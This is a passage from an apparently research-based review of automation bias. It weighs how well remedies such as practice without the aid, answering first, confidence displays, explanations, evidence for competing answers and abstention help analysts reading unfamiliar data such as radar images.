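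Overlooking an unmarked target is not always over-reliance, because looking for one takes a full search, which becomes less worthwhile as the aid improves. Of the images without a box, 42% contained a target when the aid was right half the time, compared with only 4% when it was 95% accurate. Someone who wants to finish quickly therefore has a reason to search less carefully with a better aid, although in mammograms or satellite images, finding the targets in that 4% could be all that matters.

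A more accurate aid also leaves fewer errors to catch. People with the 90% accurate aid missed a larger share of the targets their aid left unmarked than people with the 70% accurate aid, but they missed fewer than half as many in total. Complacency, the habit of checking less because automation usually works, reduced the benefit of the better aid but did not eliminate it.

### Errors that keep people alert

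The link between an accurate aid and careless checking is weaker than it first appeared. Gastelum and colleagues had reported it in two of the letter-search experiments. But in the full results of the second, which had 587 people, the drop in how many of the aid's errors people caught could be due to chance when those errors were all of one kind. As the aid's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the share of false boxes that people rejected fell from 78% to 64%, and the share of unmarked targets they found fell from 48% to 37%.

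A few people seem to have caused much of the decline in rejecting false boxes. Five participants accepted all or nearly all of the false boxes with the 70% accurate aid, and 11 did with the 90% accurate aid. People also accepted false boxes faster than they rejected them, as one would expect if they had not checked the ones they accepted.

How often people rejected false boxes depended heavily on the aid's mix of errors. When the aid was right 90% of the time, people rejected 89% of false boxes if these made up two thirds of its errors, but only 50% if they made up one third and the rest were unmarked targets. False boxes are easy to notice and remind people that the aid can be wrong. An aid that mostly fails by leaving targets unmarked gives few such reminders. When two thirds of the errors were false boxes, people even rejected a larger share of them as the aid became more accurate, from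 58% at 70% accuracy to 89% at 90% accuracy.

People's guesses about the aid's accuracy fit this explanation. In the group whose aid was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it erred, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Overestimating the aid may have made people careless, or failing to notice its errors may have led them to overestimate it. The two probably reinforce each other.

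These experiments are limited because the 95% accurate aid made only two errors of each kind and participants earned two dollars however well they did. Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake may check more carefully.

### From ten minutes to ten years

The letter search took most people around ten minutes, which is a short time to use an aid. An analyst who works with the same aid for years has far more time to learn when it fails, but also to get used to it being right.

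*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention. Skitka's students faced such competition because they tracked a target while monitoring gauges and a map, whereas the people searching for a T had no other task. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency affects both beginners and experts and that simple practice does not remove it. This need not contradict the radiology experiments in which specialists caught more errors, because skill at reading a scan helps only when the specialist looks at it.

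Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera with a similar finding. People made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, possibly because users keep checking an aid that is sometimes less accurate.

Trust in an aid can decline over repeated use. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, people looked for undersea threats over several sessions with a good but imperfect aid. They accepted about 25% of its invalid calls and rejected about 20% of its valid ones, and their trust declined over the sessions. The sessions also tired them, so the decline could reflect fatigue as much as experience with the aid.

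First impressions of an aid can also persist after its reliability changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants used an aid whose reliability changed during the experiment, and they received immediate feedback on their answers. The aid's initial reliability influenced how much they trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes and declined whether reliability rose or fell.

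This is a particular danger when the data source changes and the aid does not. An analyst who has used an aid on photographs for five years has seen it name thousands of vehicles correctly, and she could check most of those labels at a glance. If the same program starts labelling radar images, her experience with it comes from the wrong kind of data. A colleague who has never used the program but knows how such systems learn might ask how many radar images its developers trained it on. The quiz in the aircraft experiments did not test that kind of knowledge. One of its two questions asked people to pick out the main types of machine learning, which someone could do correctly without knowing when a particular aid is likely to fail.

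## What reduces over-reliance when the data are unfamiliar?

When an automated aid labels radar images for an analyst who can't read them, she can avoid its mistakes either by learning to read radar or by getting reliable information about when the aid is likely to be wrong. Many of the remedies that researchers have tested instead try to make people think harder before they accept a recommendation, which helps only if they can make some sense of the image themselves.

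Suppose a newcomer to radar judges 100 images, each with two possible answers. She does no better than guessing, and her automated aid is right on 80 of them. They disagree on 50 images, and the aid is right on 40 of those. If she always follows the aid, she gets 80 images right and accepts all 20 wrong recommendations. If a warning about automation bias persuades her to keep her own answer in half of the disagreements, she rejects 5 wrong recommendations but also 20 correct ones, and her accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. A researcher who counted only the accepted errors would wrongly conclude that the warning helped.

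*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that the most promising approach is to get people to verify recommendations themselves. This is good advice for people who know the data source, but newcomers have a harder time verifying recommendations. The review also finds that people rely on AI more when its answers are hard to verify.

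### Practice without the aid

Practice changes what an analyst can see in a radar image. She would first classify images alone, checking after each one whether she was right, and start using the aid only later. If she had the aid from the start, she could copy its labels and learn little. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a finding that people retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them.

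Practice also makes checking more worthwhile. In the earlier example, an analyst who was right on 60% of radar images was right in only 12 of her 44 disagreements with the aid, or 27%. If practice raises her accuracy to 75%, she will be right in 15 of 35 disagreements, or 43%, so a remedy that makes her stop and think is more likely to help.

Some evidence suggests that skill and knowledge help people reject wrong advice. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with an AI's help. Those who had trained in wound care, or who diagnosed better to begin with, agreed with fewer false recommendations. People who choose such training may be more careful anyway, so training may not have been the cause. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns, 40 students evaluated loans, and giving them domain knowledge made them rely less on an AI's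 wrong predictions. That is better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns domain expertise rather than familiarity with the data, since anyone can read a loan application.

None of these people had to learn a new data source. The mammogram readers who trained on breast MRI did, but they had no aid that could mislead them. The case for practice therefore combines results from different studies.

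Wrong automated advice can mislead even skilled readers. Romeo and Conti report that wrong automated diagnoses of heart recordings cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from about 85% to 42%, and that of other physicians from 86% to 27%. Practice is also expensive because someone has to collect images whose correct answers are known, which for military radar means knowing what was really on the ground. The set should include plenty of images that the aid gets wrong, or the analyst may practise only on the cases where she least needs the skill.

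### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who answers before seeing the aid's recommendation has an opinion to compare with it. Researchers call this and similar methods cognitive forcing, because the methods interrupt automatic acceptance. Other versions make people wait for the recommendation, for example for 30 seconds, or show it only when people ask for it.

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but people liked it less. It helped most among those who enjoy demanding mental work. In a study of radiologists and cardiologists by Cabitza and colleagues, seeing the AI's advice first made diagnoses more accurate overall, but it also made physicians easier to mislead when the advice was wrong. Making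 people answer first can therefore reduce the benefit of a good aid.

Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three versions of it failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Violence is hard to predict, so the participants may have had little basis for forming their own answers, though the failure could have other causes.

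An experiment with visual puzzles suggests why answering before seeing the AI's answer may not protect a newcomer from over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to choose the missing panel in a pattern from eight options. The students answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The screen listed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%.

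In the 206 cases where the AI contradicted a student's first answer, each extra point of the student's confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The odds are the share of cases in which students switched divided by the share in which they did not. The effect is large over the whole scale. Students switched in 82% of cases when their confidence was 1, which is odds of about 4.5. Multiplying by 0.58 four times gives odds of about 0.5, or a switch rate of 34%, close to the 36% that Cohen and colleagues observed at a confidence of 5.

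A newcomer who answers before seeing the aid's recommendation will often have little confidence in her answer and give it up as soon as the aid recommends a different one. Switching may be sensible, since unsure people are often wrong. Cohen and colleagues did not manipulate confidence, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

But the students seem to have given up many correct answers. After seeing the AI's answer, they were right in 65% of the disagreements in which the AI was right and 34% of those in which it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues report 37% accuracy before the students saw the AI's answer. If that figure covers the same 206 cases, as the totals suggest, then about 78% of the students' first answers were right where the AI was wrong, and the students abandoned more than half of those correct answers. No group saw the AI's answer before answering, so answering first may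 still have helped.

### Telling people how sure the aid is

A confidence rating shows which recommendations to doubt, so it is useful even to someone who cannot read the image at all. It is therefore one of the few remedies that could, in principle, work from the first day with a new data source.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles of the same kind. Twenty students worked alone and got 24.6% right, about twice what they would have scored by guessing. The other 80, in four groups, saw an AI's answers, which were right on six of the ten puzzles. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI, or the probability the AI gave each option.

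| | Written explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% |

The groups with an AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the probability group scored highest. A participant who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%. Differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. The probabilities and the written explanations also came from different AI models, so some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

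Cohen and colleagues then tested a rule on the probability group's answers. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the second-highest, and otherwise to keep the student's answer. This would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students scored. The rule has not been tested with new participants, but the result suggests that the students did not use all the useful information in the probabilities.

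Showing probabilities did not help in a third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of ten questions, but it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer.

An aid's displayed confidence can seriously mislead when the aid and its user are both new to a data source. An aid trained mostly on photographs might display 90% confidence on radar images but be right on only 55% of them. An experienced radar reader would soon notice the discrepancy, but a newcomer would not. The developers would have to compare the aid's confidence with its accuracy on radar images before anyone relied on it.

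Keeping the format in which an aid expresses its confidence the same may also help. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) asked people recruited online to decide which invented films to produce. An AI advised them, expressing its confidence either in words ("likely") or as a percentage. Participants who had been made to feel inexpert accepted more recommendations when the format changed between the practice round and the main task. The task had no objectively right answers, so accepting more recommendations was not necessarily over-reliance, but the result is still a reason to avoid redesigning the display in the same week that analysts start on radar.

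### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation can make a recommendation easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes but made no visible difference in the easy and medium ones, where people could already check the answer with little effort.

This result may not extend to unfamiliar data, even though they also make a task hard. A hard maze takes more work, but anyone can follow a proposed path and see whether it runs into a wall. A newcomer to radar who reads "the bright specks match a launch rail" cannot tell whether they do.

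Cohen and colleagues' results fit this distinction. On the logic questions, students who saw the AI's written explanations scored 72.5% and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. They followed 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its errors. They could compare each step of the argument with the text of the question. On the visual puzzles, written explanations were associated with the lowest rate of error correction, although a different model wrote them. In the first puzzle experiment, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate.

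Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that when explanations included examples, people accepted more correct advice but kept fewer of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. Similarly, Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists in which heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas.

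Mishra and colleagues showed some car buyers what the aid had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately, but this did not solve the problem of over-reliance. When the two conclusions agreed, these buyers followed the aid more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them separately did not change what buyers did. An aid that reported agreement between a photograph and a radar image could mislead an analyst in the same way, especially if she could read only one of them.

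An explanation can also be clear and persuasive but misrepresent how the model reached its answer, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Readers cannot solve this problem by paying attention.

Hood's best evidence in favour of explanations comes from imagery analysts, with an average of eight years' experience, who counted four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. One group saw a single count from the AI, while the other saw counts from six models, with statistics for choosing the best one. The answers of the group that saw six counts were off by an average of 3.94, compared with 6.06 for the group that saw one.

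The analysts who saw more detail did not stay closer to the AI's count, and Hood found no difference in how engaged the two groups were. Hood suggests that the detailed format may have helped people think better. A more specific possibility is that it showed the AI's uncertainty to people who could do the task themselves. In the sample screen, the six models' counts ranged from 4 to 26, and almost anyone who saw that range would be wary of trusting a single count. A newcomer might learn from the same screen that the AI's count was uncertain but have no better count to offer. The result is also somewhat fragile because only 47 of the 75 analysts who started the experiment finished it.

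In a follow-up, 124 current and former business analysts and editors looked for errors in text, and some could choose how much detail the AI gave. About 89% of those with a choice finished, compared with 45% of those without. Hood reports that having a choice made people who saw the simple format as accurate as those who saw the detailed one. But because dropout was so unequal, those who finished with a choice may not have been comparable to those who finished without one. Hood also prints the same pair of averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for the number of errors and for how much people said they relied on the AI, so one pair is probably a mistake.

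### Showing evidence for and against each answer

An aid can show the evidence for and against several possible answers instead of recommending one. Miller proposed this approach, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses which answer to examine. The aim is to stop people from fixing on the aid's first suggestion.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version with house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it, a second saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels without a prediction. The AI calculated the strength of each piece of evidence as

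weight of evidence = log(chance of the feature if the hypothesis is true / chance of the feature if it is false)

If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses are in a certain district, then a house's location there is evidence for a high price, with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight means the evidence counts against the hypothesis.

People who saw evidence for every price level made more accurate judgments than either of the other groups and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. When the AI was right, they relied on it slightly less than the group that saw a recommendation.

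Le and colleagues chose a task that required no specialist knowledge. They also expect people to disregard evidence that is statistically strong but irrelevant, as a clinician would ignore dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against skin-cancer diagnoses, where this kind of judgment would matter. A newcomer to radar would not know which evidence to disregard. She might still benefit from seeing that the aid had a strong second candidate, much as side-by-side reference pictures might have helped the radar analysts in Setter and colleagues' experiment.

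People look at evidence when it is easy to reach and read. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026; also a chapter of Sun's thesis), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents on which each verdict was based, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

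Participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, but neither significantly changed how often they used the verdicts. Participants may have checked less when they had an explanation, since 83% of those without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one.

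Everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so its effect on over-reliance is unknown, and the results can't show that evidence works better than explanations. Rejecting a verdict also had no downside for participants, and they rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. In a busy office, "do more research" takes up hours of someone's time.

The documents were in ordinary English, but participants still had trouble judging them. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so some people treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Someone who cannot interpret a radar image might similarly judge the evidence by how technical it looks.

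### An aid that sometimes gives no answer

An aid can also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. The newcomer then does not have to recognise a wrong recommendation, but she must interpret a difficult image without help.

Suppose an aid would be right on 80 of 100 radar images if it answered on all of them. Instead it abstains on 20, including 8 it would have gotten right, so it is right on 72 of the other 80, or 90%. If an analyst new to radar follows the aid on those 80 and gets 12 of the remaining 20 right herself, the total is 84. If she gets only 8 right, the total is 80, the same as if the aid had never abstained and she had always followed it. If she passes the 20 images to an experienced radar reader who gets 16 right, the total is 88. Abstention therefore helps a newcomer most when she can ask someone more experienced.

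The aid also has to abstain on the images it is likely to get wrong. If it abstained on 20 at random, it would still be right on only 80% of the rest, and the newcomer would usually do worse on those 20 than the aid would have.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* examines how an AI's abstention affects how people treat its later advice. 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers then compared how often the two groups adopted its recommendations on the last two decisions.

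| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and non-experts, but the drop of about five points among the non-experts could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. When their first answer was poor, their acceptance of the AI's recommendation fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment if the AI always advised, but did not fall if it sometimes abstained. Self-rated experts whose AI abstained also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 points in the table.

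How expert people felt predicted the effect of abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. An experienced photo analyst in her first week with radar might therefore react as an expert would, because she still thinks of herself as one. If the aid is better than she is, making her more receptive to it would help.

The experiment does not show that abstention reduces over-reliance. All the advice was sound, so nobody could accept a wrong recommendation. If an aid made mistakes, greater willingness to accept its advice could do harm as well as good. People might also assume that an aid that sometimes abstains must be right whenever it gives advice.

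### Which remedies have been tried on unfamiliar data?

None of the trials described above tested whether a remedy helps people practised with one data source reject an aid's errors when they work with a different one. The visual puzzles come closest in one respect, because the students solved few of them alone. But radar images, unlike the puzzles, can't be interpreted without knowledge from outside the image.

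| Remedy | Could it help someone who cannot read the data? | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback | Yes, by teaching them to read it | Breast MRI training, without an aid | Time, and images with known answers |
| Answering first | Probably little | Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, with no comparison group | More rejection of good advice |
| Stated confidence | Yes, if it is accurate for the new source | Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment; no significant gain | False reassurance |
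| Explanations | Only if they can check the explanation | Hood's imagery analysts, on familiar images | Time, and more persuasive errors |
| Evidence for each answer | Partly, by revealing a second candidate | Le and colleagues' house prices | Slightly less use of good advice |
| Abstention | Yes, if the aid abstains on the right images and someone else can take over | Personal finance, with only sound advice | More images to judge without help |

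Confidence ratings and letting the aid abstain are the most promising remedies for a newcomer, because the aid's developers can test them on radar images before she arrives. Explanations, evidence and having her answer before she sees the aid's recommendation should become more useful as she learns. Their drawbacks are also easier to justify then, since more of her objections will be correct.

This order is an extrapolation, and its weakness is that an analyst who relies on confidence ratings in her first months may never get the unaided practice that would let her notice when those ratings are wrong. An employer could prevent this by setting aside some images with known answers for her to read without the aid, even though she would make more mistakes on them than the aid would.
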